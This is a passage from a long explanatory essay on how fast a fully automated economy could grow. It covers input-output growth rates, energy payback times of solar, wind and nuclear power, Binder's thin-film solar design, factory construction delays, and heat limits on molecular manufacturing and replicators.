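Suppose each of the first three doublings takes a year. The next three would take 18 months in total, the three after that nine months, and so on. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into six years, which is impossible, so the pattern must break down before then. Lags would weaken the pattern from the start. With a fixed six-month lag, doubling a from 0.8 to 1.6 raises λ from 0.59 to 0.98, and doubling a again raises λ to only 1.5.

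Binder lists a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson among the estimates that agree with his. Hanson used a standard growth model in which machines take over human jobs, and found that growth rates could rise tenfold or more. A year earlier, he had suggested much faster growth based on historical jumps. Growth sped up about a hundredfold when farming replaced hunting, and again when industry replaced farming. Another jump of that size would bring doubling times down to days. Hanson called this evidence weak, and it doesn't show what the factories would be like.

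A 1980 NASA summer study described a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and use sunlight and lunar soil to build a copy of itself in about a year. Its designers expected Earth to keep supplying some light parts that are hard to make, such as electronics. Nobody built the factory, so the study shows only that engineers thought a year was a reasonable target.

One engineer who commented on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* had separately estimated that a machine shop with human staff could duplicate itself in about a year. The estimate fell to about five weeks if the shop ran continuously, used shorter-lived equipment and made everything five times smaller. Reducing the size had the largest effect, because many machining processes take less time on smaller parts. The engineer acknowledged that this does not apply to ovens and electric motors.

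### Whether chip production could keep up

Robots need chips, and chip factories are among the hardest factories to build. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which robots mine the raw materials for chip factories, then build and run the factories. Some readers of Binder's series doubted that such a complicated industry could double every year.

Binder, who posts online as djbinder, answered that chip production needs only a small share of physical capital in an economy with the right mix, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. Suppose a chip factory takes three years to build. At λ = 0.8, the economy grows elevenfold in that time, so chip output can keep pace only if about ten factories are under construction for every one in operation. An economy could afford this if chip factories were a small enough part of the total. As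 a rough guide, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive still leaves λ at 0.46.

This answer works better for an economy that is already growing steadily than for the first few years. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on specialised suppliers, so more money would not immediately produce more of these machines. Factories could make older kinds of chips more easily, though these need more power for the same amount of computing. Binder said he was sceptical of a chip bottleneck but had not investigated it in detail, and that one could be hidden within a larger industry in his model. Chips therefore seem more likely to delay fast growth than to prevent it, but nobody has shown how long the delay would be.

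### What averages can hide

The same problem could affect other industries. Binder has data on purchases for 398 industries but on capital needs for only about 70 larger groups, so he assumes that every industry in a group needs the same amount of capital per dollar of output.

More detail about purchases does not seem to reduce the growth rate. The rate for the United States is 0.54 with 45 industries and 0.61 with 398, though the two calculations also use different capital data. The finer tables cannot show whether an industry needs far more capital than the rest of its group.

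Small industries can slow growth substantially only if the averages greatly understate their capital needs or some input cannot expand at all. If an industry with 1 per cent of the economy's capital really needs ten times as much, total capital rises by 9 per cent and λ falls by about 8 per cent. If it needs a hundred times as much, λ falls by half.

A real bottleneck would have to be an input that has no substitute and whose supply is slow to expand. Some metals come close. One type of hydrogen electrolyser needs iridium, and the world produces only 7 or 8 tonnes of it a year. Dysprosium, used in high-temperature magnets, occurs with other rare earths, so getting enough of it would mean mining 50 to 100 times its weight in unwanted material. But both metals have substitutes. Another type of electrolyser uses no iridium, and motors can work without dysprosium, though they perform worse.

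### Demand, permission and likelihood

The owners of machines that build machines still need a reason to keep investing. Binder argues that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Tenfold growth takes only 3.3 doublings, or five and a half years at one doubling every 20 months. Growth could continue at that rate afterwards only if people wanted new kinds of goods or governments wanted more weapons. Binder considers military competition a strong motive because, if economies doubled every year, a country two years ahead of its rival would have four times its production.

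Binder also considers work that machines cannot do. If one task in twenty still needed people, he says, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes that those workers can learn the remaining task. Regulation could also slow growth, but he expects some country to allow the robots because the profits would be large.

An Effective Altruism Forum user who shared the podcast interview Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, liked Binder's essay but thought his analyses show only that an industrial explosion is possible and give very little indication of how likely it is. This is a fair description of the growth calculation, which assumes full automation and does not estimate its probability. The essay's arguments about competition do bear on likelihood, but the input-output tables provide no evidence for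 them.

A fully automated economy could still grow slowly if it put little of its surplus into expansion. With a maximum λ of 0.59, an economy that used only a twentieth of its available surplus this way would grow at about 3 per cent a year, however capable its robots were. Binder is therefore not quite right when he writes, in the first part of his series, that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation will not happen.

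## Energy payback time as a limit on growth

In Binder's calculations for present production methods, running an automated economy on solar panels and batteries lowers λ from about 0.8 to 0.45 per year. Today's solar panels take around a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, which limits how fast a solar-powered economy can add panels. How fast such an economy could grow depends on how far engineers can shorten this payback time.

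### From payback time to growth rate

The energy payback time of a power source is the e/p of the basic inequality. If we call it T, which here is a time and not a temperature, the inequality becomes

λ ≤ 1/T

and the doubling time cannot be shorter than 0.693T.

Suppose a square metre of solar panel takes 1,200 megajoules to make and install, and delivers an average of 40 watts, or 3.5 megajoules a day. The energy payback time, T, is then just under 350 days, and the doubling time is at least eight months.

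The inequality ignores wear. If every panel works for a lifetime L and then stops, the fastest growth rate satisfies

λT = 1 − exp(−λL)

A panel that lasts only as long as its energy payback time, T, allows no growth, because it produces only enough energy to replace itself. A panel that lasts 2T allows growth at 80 per cent of the rate 1/T, and one that lasts 5T allows growth within 1 per cent of that rate. Fast growth therefore requires long-lived equipment only if payback is slow.

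### Payback times today

*Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), a survey from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems, puts the energy payback time of solar power at about one year and its lifetime at about 20 years. The payback time varies considerably with location. For the same Chinese-made rooftop panels, pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) gives 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada.

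Sunshine explains only part of that difference. Analysts usually count a panel's electricity as the fuel that power stations would have burned to generate it, so the calculated energy payback time is shorter in countries with inefficient power stations. The historical series in the previous year's edition, Philipps and Warmuth (2025), assumes a power-station efficiency of 35 per cent, so it counts each joule of solar electricity as 2.9 joules of fuel.

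This convention can understate solar power's payback time in an economy that runs on electricity alone. It makes no difference for a factory that already uses electricity, because it multiplies both the input and the output by 2.9. But if a factory burns fuel for heat, electricity would have to replace that fuel roughly joule for joule. A payback time of one year by the usual convention could therefore be anywhere from one to 2.9 years in an all-electric economy.

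Manufacturers' assessments usually give large modern wind turbines an energy payback time of 6 to 12 months. Older figures are much longer. In *Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners*, Kessides and Wade (2011) used Japanese data from 2002 that gave 3.39 years for wind and 0.15 years for coal, but they called the data considerably outdated, especially for wind.

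A rough count of materials suggests that nuclear power has a short energy payback time. A reactor delivering one gigawatt might contain 60,000 tonnes of steel and half a million tonnes of concrete. At 20 megajoules per kilogram for steel and 1 for concrete, producing these materials takes 1.7 × 10¹⁵ joules, which the reactor delivers in about three weeks. Making the turbines, pressure vessel and first load of fuel takes additional energy, so three months is a reasonable guess for the whole plant.

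| Power source | Payback time | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, India | 0.44 years | 4 months |
| Solar panels, Canada | 1.42 years | 12 months |
| Modern wind turbines | 0.5 to 1 year | 4 to 8 months |
| Wind turbines, Japan, 2002 data | 3.39 years | 28 months |
| Coal power, Japan, 2002 data | 0.15 years | 5 weeks |
| Nuclear power, rough estimate | 3 months | 2 months |

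The figures for coal and nuclear power count the energy used for equipment and its supplies but not the energy in the fuel, so they hold only while fuel is plentiful. None of the doubling times includes construction delays.

A commenter on Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* cited the energy payback time of solar panels to argue that the report's shortest doubling times were too short. A self-replicating factory has to collect enough energy to make its daughter factory's panels, so it cannot double in days if its panels take a year to generate the energy used to make them. Another reader replied that there is no hard physical reason for solar payback time to stay at a year, since duckweed collects enough sunlight to double in a day or two. The objection is right about today's panels, and refuting it for future ones requires describing what a panel with a shorter payback time would be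 made of.

Ordinary progress would take far too long to cut the energy payback time of solar panels from a year to ten days. Philipps and Warmuth found that payback time fell by 12.8 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, so halving it takes about five doublings. At that rate, reaching ten days would take 26 doublings, which would bring cumulative production to about 80 million times today's level. Reaching it sooner would require a different kind of panel.

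### Energy cannibalism

A growing fleet of power plants uses part of its output to build more plants. If the fleet grows at a rate λ and its plants have an energy payback time T, construction takes a share λT of the output. The physicist and engineer Joshua Pearce called this effect energy cannibalism.

Pearce (2008), in *Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology*, calculated that nuclear power would have to grow by 10.5 per cent a year from 2010 to 2050 to replace fossil fuels and meet new demand. At that rate, nuclear power would increase more than fiftyfold. The energy to build new reactors would have to come from existing reactors or from fossil fuels, and using fossil fuels would reduce the emissions savings.

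At a growth rate of 10.5 per cent a year, λ is 0.10. If reactors pay back their energy in three months, construction takes 2.5 per cent of the fleet's output. If they needed three years, it would take 30 per cent, and if they needed ten, all of it. The argument is therefore strong only if the payback time is much longer than the materials count suggests. Pearce's argument about uranium is stronger. As ores get poorer, miners have to process more rock for each kilogram of uranium, and he found that nuclear power would stop offsetting emissions while the ore was still significantly richer than the grade at which it would stop yielding net energy. *Limitations of Nuclear Power as a Sustainable Energy Source* suggests using less energy to make nuclear fuel, for instance by enriching uranium in gas centrifuges.

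Solar power has been growing faster than nuclear power does in Pearce's scenario. According to Philipps and Warmuth, the world's installed solar capacity grew from 1,555 to 2,157 gigawatts during 2024. If the energy payback time T was one year, building the extra 602 gigawatts took about a third of the energy that all installed panels delivered that year, leaving two-thirds as a net gain.

Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010), in *Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth*, distinguished a fleet's critical growth rate, at which it yields no net energy, from its optimum growth rate, at which it yields the most. Without wear or delays, a fleet with a T of one year that does not grow delivers ten times its initial yearly output over ten years. If it grows steadily at λ = 0.24, it delivers 32 times its initial yearly output, after supplying the energy for its own construction.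 The optimum steady rate over the ten years is about 0.89, which raises the total to roughly 900 times the initial yearly output, even though construction uses 89 per cent of the energy produced. At the critical rate, λ = 1, construction uses all of it.

Energy cannibalism is an investment, and whether it is worth making depends on how long people are willing to wait for the return. It becomes a physical limit only when the growth rate λ reaches 1/T, where T is the energy payback time.

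Kessides and Wade showed that a more common measure, energy return on investment (EROI), can hide this limit. EROI is the energy a plant delivers over its lifetime divided by the energy used to build and run it. In the Japanese data, coal and wind both had an EROI of 6. But building a coal plant took 0.4 per cent of its lifetime output and running it took 16 per cent, while building a wind turbine took 11 per cent and running it took 6 per cent. Kessides and Wade found that if 20 per cent of each technology's output were reinvested, coal capacity could double in 1.3 years and wind capacity in 28.5.

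Kessides and Wade concluded that renewable sources face deep physical limits to growth, which they thought no economic policy could relax. Their result for wind depends almost entirely on its old payback time of 3.39 years. Reinvesting a fifth of the output then gives growth of 0.2/3.39 = 0.059 per year, and wear over a 30-year life removes 0.033 of that, leaving 0.026. Better turbines have removed most of this limit. With a payback time of nine months, the same calculation gives 0.23 per year, so wind capacity would double in about three years.

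### Solar power as the slowest sector

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, June 2026) extends the idea of payback to every industry. A sector's payback time is how long it takes to produce enough of its own product to replace its capital, including what its suppliers need. Steelmakers, for example, must produce enough to replace the steel in their mills, in the machines that built the mills, and so on. No economy that depends on a sector can grow faster than the inverse of that sector's payback time.

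He uses the same American tables as before, with plants running nearly all the time and without the equipment that only human workers need.

| Sector | Payback with today's energy sources | Payback in an electrified solar economy |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
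| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Growth rate λ of the whole economy | 1.15 per year | 0.48 per year |

Today's power stations appear to pay back their energy very quickly, partly because the calculation counts only electricity, while fuel supplies much of the energy for making steel and cement. In the electrified economy, power plants have to provide that energy too. A payback time of 1.6 years limits λ to 0.64, and the other sectors' energy needs lower the limit to 0.48.

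Binder still prefers solar power for rapid growth. He estimates that solar, nuclear and fossil power could all pay back within days or weeks at their physical limits, but fossil fuels would run out and damage the climate, and nuclear plants take a long time to build. If a builder commits the energy for a plant evenly over a construction time τ, the fastest possible growth rate is

λ = ln(1 + τ/T)/τ

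With an energy payback time T of three months and a construction time of five years, the growth rate is 0.61 per year. Nuclear capacity would then take 14 months to double, compared with two months if construction took no time.

Lemoine (2025), in *Energy and Growth*, used economic theory to reach the related conclusion that only a manufactured energy source, such as solar panels, can fuel growth in the long run. To do so, it needs either a sufficiently high EROI and inputs that can substitute for one another, or robots made from robots and energy. Lemoine adds that coal and oil may have been necessary stages between an economy based on wood and crops and one based on solar power.

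### Embodied energy and the Gibbs floor

The payback time of a solar panel is

T = (mass per square metre × embodied energy per kilogram)/(power per square metre)

Engineers can try to improve any of the three, but sunlight limits the power and thermodynamics sets a minimum for the embodied energy. The Gibbs floor is the least energy that thermodynamics allows for making a material from its natural sources.

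For example, the most common iron ore is hematite, Fe₂O₃. Splitting one mole of it into iron and oxygen at 25 °C takes at least 742 kilojoules of free energy, whatever furnace or catalyst is used. The mole contains 112 grams of iron, so the minimum is 742/0.112 kilojoules per kilogram of iron, or 6.6 megajoules per kilogram. The same calculation for aluminium oxide gives a minimum of 29 megajoules per kilogram of aluminium.

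Binder compared 123 materials with their floors. These are some of the values he uses in his solar design, in megajoules per kilogram.

| Material | Current processes | Gibbs floor |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Carbon steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene sheet | 28 | 17.5 |
| Silicon for power electronics | 66 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Porcelain | 11 | 0.02 |

The usual figure for aluminium, more than 150, is about twice his because it includes the fuel burned to generate the electricity. The best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have hardly changed that ratio. Getting closer to the minimum usually takes extra equipment, such as more stages of heat recovery, and building that equipment takes energy.

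A floor below zero means that the overall reaction releases free energy. Most copper ores contain sulphur, and turning the sulphur into sulphuric acid releases more free energy than separating the copper takes. In practice, producing copper still requires an energy input. If crushing and grinding take 60 megajoules per tonne of rock, a fairly typical figure, and each tonne of copper requires 200 tonnes of rock, these steps alone use 12 megajoules per kilogram of copper.

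Recycling avoids much of this energy, since scrap steel only needs to be melted. But it cannot help a rapidly growing economy much, because doubling a stock of metal takes as much new metal as the stock already contains.

Better processes could roughly halve the energy needed to make bulk metals and plastics. That would reduce a payback time of one year to about six months. Reducing it to days requires using far less material.

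### A solar system designed to last one year

An ordinary solar module weighs 11.6 kilograms per square metre, according to Philipps and Warmuth. Glass makes up two-thirds of this and the aluminium frame an eighth, while the silicon that converts the light makes up less than 3 per cent. Most of the mass is there so the module can survive outdoors for decades.

In an economy that doubles every few weeks, hardly any panels would be old, so Binder designed a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, weighs 0.1 kilograms per square metre, and lies directly on the ground, held down with steel staples. The film has two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. The upper layer converts visible light and the lower one converts infrared. Each layer is half a micrometre thick, enough to absorb about 99 per cent of the light it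 can use.

Making and laying a square metre of film takes 4.1 megajoules. Plastic sheets account for nearly half of this, and an aluminium oxide coating that keeps moisture out accounts for nearly a third. At a sunny site that receives an average of 200 watts per square metre, a square metre of film with 25 per cent efficiency delivers 40 watts after a 20 per cent allowance for dust, heat and other losses. Its energy payback time is therefore about 28 hours (4.1 megajoules divided by 40 watts).

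Factories also need power at night and are often far from the sunniest land. Binder's main design stores energy for the night and transmits it 1,000 kilometres.

For storage, he chose batteries that turn iron ore into iron when charging and let the iron rust when discharging. Making a battery material from scratch usually takes far more energy than the battery can hold. Iron ore largely avoids this because it needs little preparation, but each megajoule of storage capacity still takes 3.8 megajoules to build. Supplying one watt for a 12-hour night requires 43,000 joules of storage, which takes about 0.16 megajoules to build. The batteries charge at 1.55 volts and discharge at 1.0, and after other losses they return only about 55 per cent of the energy. Lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90 per cent but take roughly ten times as much material per megajoule.

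Sending power a long way takes even more material. The fraction of power lost in a direct-current line is

loss = ρLj/V

where ρ is the resistivity of the metal, L the length of the line, j the current per unit of cross-section and V the voltage. Binder's figures imply about 1.9 amperes per square millimetre in aluminium wires at 500,000 volts, which loses around 11 per cent over 1,000 kilometres. Modern lines lose about 3 per cent. Halving the loss would double the amount of aluminium, so for rapid growth it is better to waste some power than to make thicker wires. Raising the voltage saves metal but requires taller and heavier towers.

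The next table shows the energy needed for each watt that the system delivers on average, using current processes.

| Distance, with storage | Panels, MJ | Cables, converters and lines, MJ | Batteries, MJ | Payback | Payback at the Gibbs floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 500 km | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 7.2 days | 2.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
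| 3,000 km | 0.20 | 2.06 | 0.19 | 28.4 days | 9.9 days |

At 1,000 kilometres, the power lines and electrical equipment take almost four times as much energy to build as the panels. Building factories next to the solar fields would save more energy than any plausible improvement in the film. Without storage, an on-site system would have a payback time of 1.7 days, but its factories would stand idle at night. Over 1,000 kilometres, leaving out the batteries raises the payback time to 12.3 days, because a line that carries the midday peak needs about 2.5 times as much conductor.

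### Young factories and their energy

A payback time of 10.4 days gives a growth rate λ of 35 per year and a doubling time of about a week. But this counts only the energy the factories use to make the solar power system, not the energy needed to build the factories.

In an ordinary economy, the energy used to make a smelter's steel and concrete adds little to the energy used per unit of output, because it is spread over decades of production. In a fast-growing economy, most smelters are a few weeks old and have produced very little. At a growth rate λ, the average age of a machine is 1/λ.

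Suppose a machine makes n units a day, each unit takes E joules to make, and building the machine took C joules. For every machine in operation, the economy must add λ machines a day, which takes λC joules a day. The energy per unit is therefore

E + λC/n

Binder calls C/(nE) the breakeven time b, which is how long a machine must run before as much energy has passed through it as went into building it. Each manufacturing step adds some time t to the payback time of the solar system, and the factory for that step increases this to t(1 + λb). Adding up all the steps gives

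T = T₀ + λK

where T₀ is the sum of the t's, or the payback time without factories, and K is the sum of each t multiplied by its b. Growth is fastest when λT = 1, so

Kλ² + T₀λ = 1

Aluminium smelting makes the largest contribution to K. An electrolytic smelting cell designed to last a year takes about 2.6 terajoules to build, mostly for its carbon blocks and steel shell. It uses 62 terajoules a year to produce 810 tonnes of aluminium, so b is about 16 days. Smelting adds 3 days to T₀ and therefore 46 square days to K. Factories for power electronics have a much longer b of 151 days but add only 17 square days, because the system needs so little silicon.

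Across 36 processes, T₀ is 10.4 days and K is 154 square days. The positive solution is

λ = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154))/(2 × 154) = 0.054 per day

or 20 per year, which is a doubling time of 13 days. At this rate T is nearly 19 days, of which the factories account for more than 8.

Faster production alone brings diminishing returns. If each step took half as much direct energy but the factories stayed the same, T₀ would fall to 5.2 days and K would stay at 154, so the doubling time would fall only from 13 to 11 days. Shortening it much further would also require lighter factories.

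### Delays in the supply chain

The lag factor from the whole-economy calculation also applies here, with a lag of days. Binder finds that the average joule is used only 2.4 days before the system first produces power, if the factories are next to one another and robots work without waiting. Much of that delay comes from waiting for sunrise. Copper and nickel each take a week to refine, but they account for only about 4 per cent of the energy.

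The factories take longer to build. Binder allows two to three weeks for most of them and up to five for the hottest, because their brick linings crack if they heat up too fast. Including all these delays raises the doubling time of the main design from 13 to 16 days.

| Design | Doubling time without delays | Doubling time with delays |
|---|---|---|
| On the spot, no storage | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
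| On the spot, with storage | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 13 days | 16 days |

Materials also spend time in transit and in queues. Even with 12-day delays between steps, Binder's doubling times stay between about ten days and a month.

These results assume factories up to six times lighter than today's for most of the important processes and 19 times lighter for transport. As a check, Binder recalculated the 1,000-kilometre design with the amount of capital American industry actually uses and got a doubling time of 32 days, excluding delays.

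Real factories take much longer than three weeks to build. The 32-day figure corresponds to a K of about 1,700 square days if T₀ stays the same. If each factory also took six months to build, with the energy used evenly over that time, the doubling time would be about two months. If each took two years, it would be about four months. Doubling in weeks therefore depends on much faster construction as well as thin films, but doubling within a few months does not depend on faster construction.

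### How much weight the estimate can bear

Binder published this work on an internet forum. He developed the solar design with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model from Anthropic, and used Claude Opus 4.8 to size the factories. Claude also estimated how long each factory would take to build. Nobody has built even a prototype of the system, and Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously.

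The doubling time would still be fairly short if his energy estimates were much too low. If every component and factory took three times as much energy as he estimates, it would rise from 13 days to 29 days. With ten times as much, it would be just under 12 weeks. The conclusion that energy permits doubling within a few months is therefore much more reliable than any figure in days.

The perovskite film and the batteries' catalyst have the least practical experience behind them. Perovskites degrade in moisture, heat and ultraviolet light, and no manufacturer has yet made this kind of two-layer film on a large scale. Researchers have tested the catalyst, a mixture of iron, nitrogen and carbon, for hundreds of hours, which is well short of a year (8,760 hours). Binder says a simpler catalyst would reduce the batteries' efficiency from 55 to about 50 per cent.

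Durability has little effect on the growth rate while the fleet is growing quickly. If the film lasted only a month and the batteries 20 days, replacing them would lengthen the 13-day doubling time by about a day, since most of the fleet would still be new. Durability would matter much more once growth slowed and the owners had to keep replacing the whole fleet. They would probably switch to sturdier panels by then.

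Scarce elements could be a bigger obstacle at the start. Enough film and batteries to deliver 18 terawatts, about the world's present energy use, would contain 1.6 million tonnes of iodine. Known reserves are 6.3 million tonnes, but producing 1.6 million tonnes would take about 50 years at the current rate of a little over 30,000 tonnes a year. At 100 terawatts, the system would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Binder suggests getting iodine from seawater, which holds about 0.06 grams per tonne. Lifting enough seawater by ten metres would take around 4 megajoules per square metre of film, about as much energy as making the rest of the film, and would add less than two days to the payback time. He expects that other designs could do without caesium.

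By contrast, 18 terawatts of film would need about 46 million tonnes of plastic, roughly a tenth of the world's annual production.

The 16-day figure describes the fastest growth of one particular design. A better design could grow faster, so the figure is not a physical limit like the Gibbs floor. It is mainly useful as a counterexample to the claim that the payback time of solar power must keep growth slow.

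Even if a solar power system can double in 16 days, the whole economy would grow more slowly. In Binder's tables for present production methods, making all energy free raises λ for the whole economy only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of five and a half months. This is about three times as fast as the electrified economy with ordinary solar panels. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods then limit growth. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but vehicles, robots and computer chips might, because they need long supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. He has not calculated payback times for improved versions of those industries, which are much harder to work out from physics than the payback time of a sheet of plastic film.

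## Whether molecular manufacturing could go faster

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way to make products without most of the long supply chains that vehicles, robots and chips need today. Machines much smaller than a cell would place molecules one by one under programmed control, and the same machines could build a motor, a computer or more of themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out the idea in *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), his doctoral thesis at MIT, and then in the book *Nanosystems* (1992). Nobody has built such a system, so all the claimed speeds come from calculation.

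### Why small machines work faster

Suppose a robot arm of length L moves its tip at speed v. Each cycle takes a time proportional to L/v. If each part the arm handles is a fixed fraction of the arm's mass, the time it needs to handle its own mass in parts is also proportional to L/v. An arm a tenth as long, moving at the same speed, handles its own mass in a tenth of the time. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives the same rule for molecular assemblers.

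Small machines can move as fast as large ones because the stress a moving part puts on itself depends on its density and the square of its speed, not on its size. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler as arguing in 2003 that shrinking moving parts a millionfold makes them repeat their motions a million times as often and raises a factory's output per kilogram by the same factor.

His own design achieves only part of this gain. The arm in *Nanosystems* moves at only a centimetre a second, over arcs of 10 nanometres (billionths of a metre), so it can do a million operations a second. It contains 4 million atoms, so if each operation adds one atom, the arm needs four seconds to place as many atoms as it contains.

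Drag is one reason for moving the arm so slowly. If the drag force is proportional to speed, so is the energy wasted in each operation. A faster arm also performs more operations each second, so the heat drag produces per second is proportional to the square of the speed. At a metre a second, the arm would work 100 times as fast but give off 10,000 times as much heat from drag.

An ordinary industrial robot is not so far behind the tiny arm, which handles its own weight in four seconds. A 500-kilogram robot that moves a 50-kilogram part every ten seconds handles its own weight in 100 seconds. What the arm starts with matters more than its speed. It starts from molecules, while the robot moves finished parts that other factories have to make first.

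### Drexler's desktop factory

One arm is too slow to make anything large. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, points out that an arm placing a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to build a gram of product. Making a gram an hour would take about 14 trillion arms, though together they would weigh only about a milligram.

Drexler's solution is to assemble in stages. The smallest machines join molecules into blocks, larger machines join those blocks into bigger ones, and so on through ten stages. Larger machines work more slowly. If each stage handled blocks ten times as wide as the previous stage did and took ten times as long, the last stage would take nine-tenths of the total time.

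Freitas and Merkle report that the whole system would weigh about a kilogram and make a kilogram of product in about an hour from small organic molecules in solution. If it could make all its own parts, it could copy itself in the same time. The table compares this with other published figures.

| System | Time to make its own mass |
|---|---|
| Drexler's molecular mills alone | 3 seconds |
| Drexler's manipulator arms alone | 5 seconds |
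| Drexler's desktop factory | 1 hour |
| General claim in *Nanosystems* | Less than 2.8 hours |
| Freitas's home nanofactory | 10 hours |

The figures for mills and arms come from Freitas and Merkle, and the general claim comes from Rintamaki's *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024). The last row describes a 10-kilogram appliance that makes a kilogram an hour, which Freitas assumes in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* (2006) to estimate prices. Rintamaki, who supports molecular manufacturing and wants to test it in the laboratory, thinks the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if real machines turn out slower or weaker than *Nanosystems* suggests.

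A machine that copies itself in an hour needs a lot of power. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) cites Drexler's estimate that straightforward methods would dissipate about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product. At that rate, a one-kilogram machine making a kilogram of product an hour would give off 28 kilowatts of heat. Cooling it with water that warms by 20 degrees would take 20 litres a minute.

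Drexler also thought that nearly reversible chemistry might cut the loss to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, or 28 watts. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. That figure also covers only wasted energy. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram, however efficient the machine is. Drexler's factory avoids this requirement by taking in organic molecules that some other process has already made.

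Heat is an even bigger problem close to the moving parts. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, puts the heat from working manipulator arms at about a billion watts per cubic metre, a thousand times as much as in a fast chemical reactor. If a solid block of these arms conducted heat no better than water, a block just a fifth of a millimetre thick would be ten degrees hotter in the middle than at the surface. Drexler proposed pumping coolant carrying small particles of ice through the machinery. He claimed that this could remove 100,000 watts from a cubic centimetre, which would mean melting 300 grams of ice in it every second. A desktop factory would need far less cooling per cubic centimetre, since most of its volume would be doing slower work.

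### How heat limits many replicators together

In a 2000 paper, Freitas examined the danger that tiny replicators might escape and turn all living things into copies of themselves, a scenario known as grey goo. His calculation also applies to any large population of very fast replicators.

Freitas started with a replicator of about 70 million atoms and two of Drexler's arms. The arms would take 35 seconds to place that many atoms, and he put the minimum copying time at about 100 seconds. Faster arms might cut the copying time to one second, but he thought this was probably unachievable because the extra heat would cause more errors and damage.

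Heat from the replicators would warm the planet until it radiated the heat away. If T is the Earth's mean temperature, the most heat they can release without exceeding T is

P = 4πR²εσT⁴ − P_sun

where R is the Earth's radius, ε is the emissivity of its surface (0.97 in his calculation), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and P_sun is the sunlight absorbed, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. This simple model leaves out the greenhouse effect and gives 281 kelvins for an Earth without replicators. At 300 kelvins, the first term is 2.27 × 10¹⁷ watts, so P is 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts.

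At 100 megajoules per kilogram and 100 seconds per copy, each kilogram of replicators gives off a megawatt, so the population reaches the limit at 52 million tonnes. A single replicator with unlimited food could theoretically multiply to that mass in under two hours, but replicators released at one place and carried by the wind would need nearly a month to spread around the world.

From then on, total power is fixed, so growth changes from exponential to linear. The population can add only 520,000 tonnes a second, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

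Freitas estimated that converting the biosphere would take about seven more months at 300 kelvins, which looks too long by his own figures. He applied the 100 megajoules to all 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, although the figure is per kilogram of finished product, and he assumed that all the energy was used in the last doubling. Living things contain enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators. At 520,000 tonnes a second, making them would take just under four weeks. The same correction reduces his better-known estimate of 20 months, for a warming of only about 4 degrees, to less than five months.

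The replicators would probably run out of fuel before they finished. Making 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of them would dissipate 1.2 × 10²³ joules, slightly more than burning the whole biosphere would release, and the diamond would store further energy. Freitas acknowledged that chemical energy alone might not be enough.

In this scenario, heat limits the total mass of the replicators but does not slow a small population. Machines this fast would reach the limit at 52 million tonnes, only about one part in 20,000 of the present human-made mass. A heavier stock would have to copy itself more slowly. If the replicators weighed as much as everything people have made, the same heat limit would let them double at most once every 17 days, and at that rate the planet would be 19 degrees warmer.

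### Can machines control chemistry this way?

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he raised two problems, which became known as fat fingers and sticky fingers. Controlling a reaction means controlling ten or so atoms around the reaction site, and there is no room for that many manipulators. The atom being moved would also stick to the manipulator instead of coming off in the right place.

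In a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, Smalley added that a machine would need something like an enzyme to control a reaction properly. Enzymes work in water, and chemistry in water cannot make steel or crystalline silicon. So Drexler would have to either use water-based chemistry, which was known to work but could not make the materials he wanted, or rely on chemistry that nobody had shown to work.

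Drexler replied that his machines need no fingers, because a tool would carry a reactive molecule bonded to its tip and press it against the right spot. According to Rintamaki, Drexler argued that this takes about three atoms near the site, not ten, and cited experiments in which researchers had placed single atoms.

Thermal vibration is a related worry, and it is easier to calculate. The tip of an arm with stiffness k wanders by a typical distance of

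σ = √(k_BT/k)

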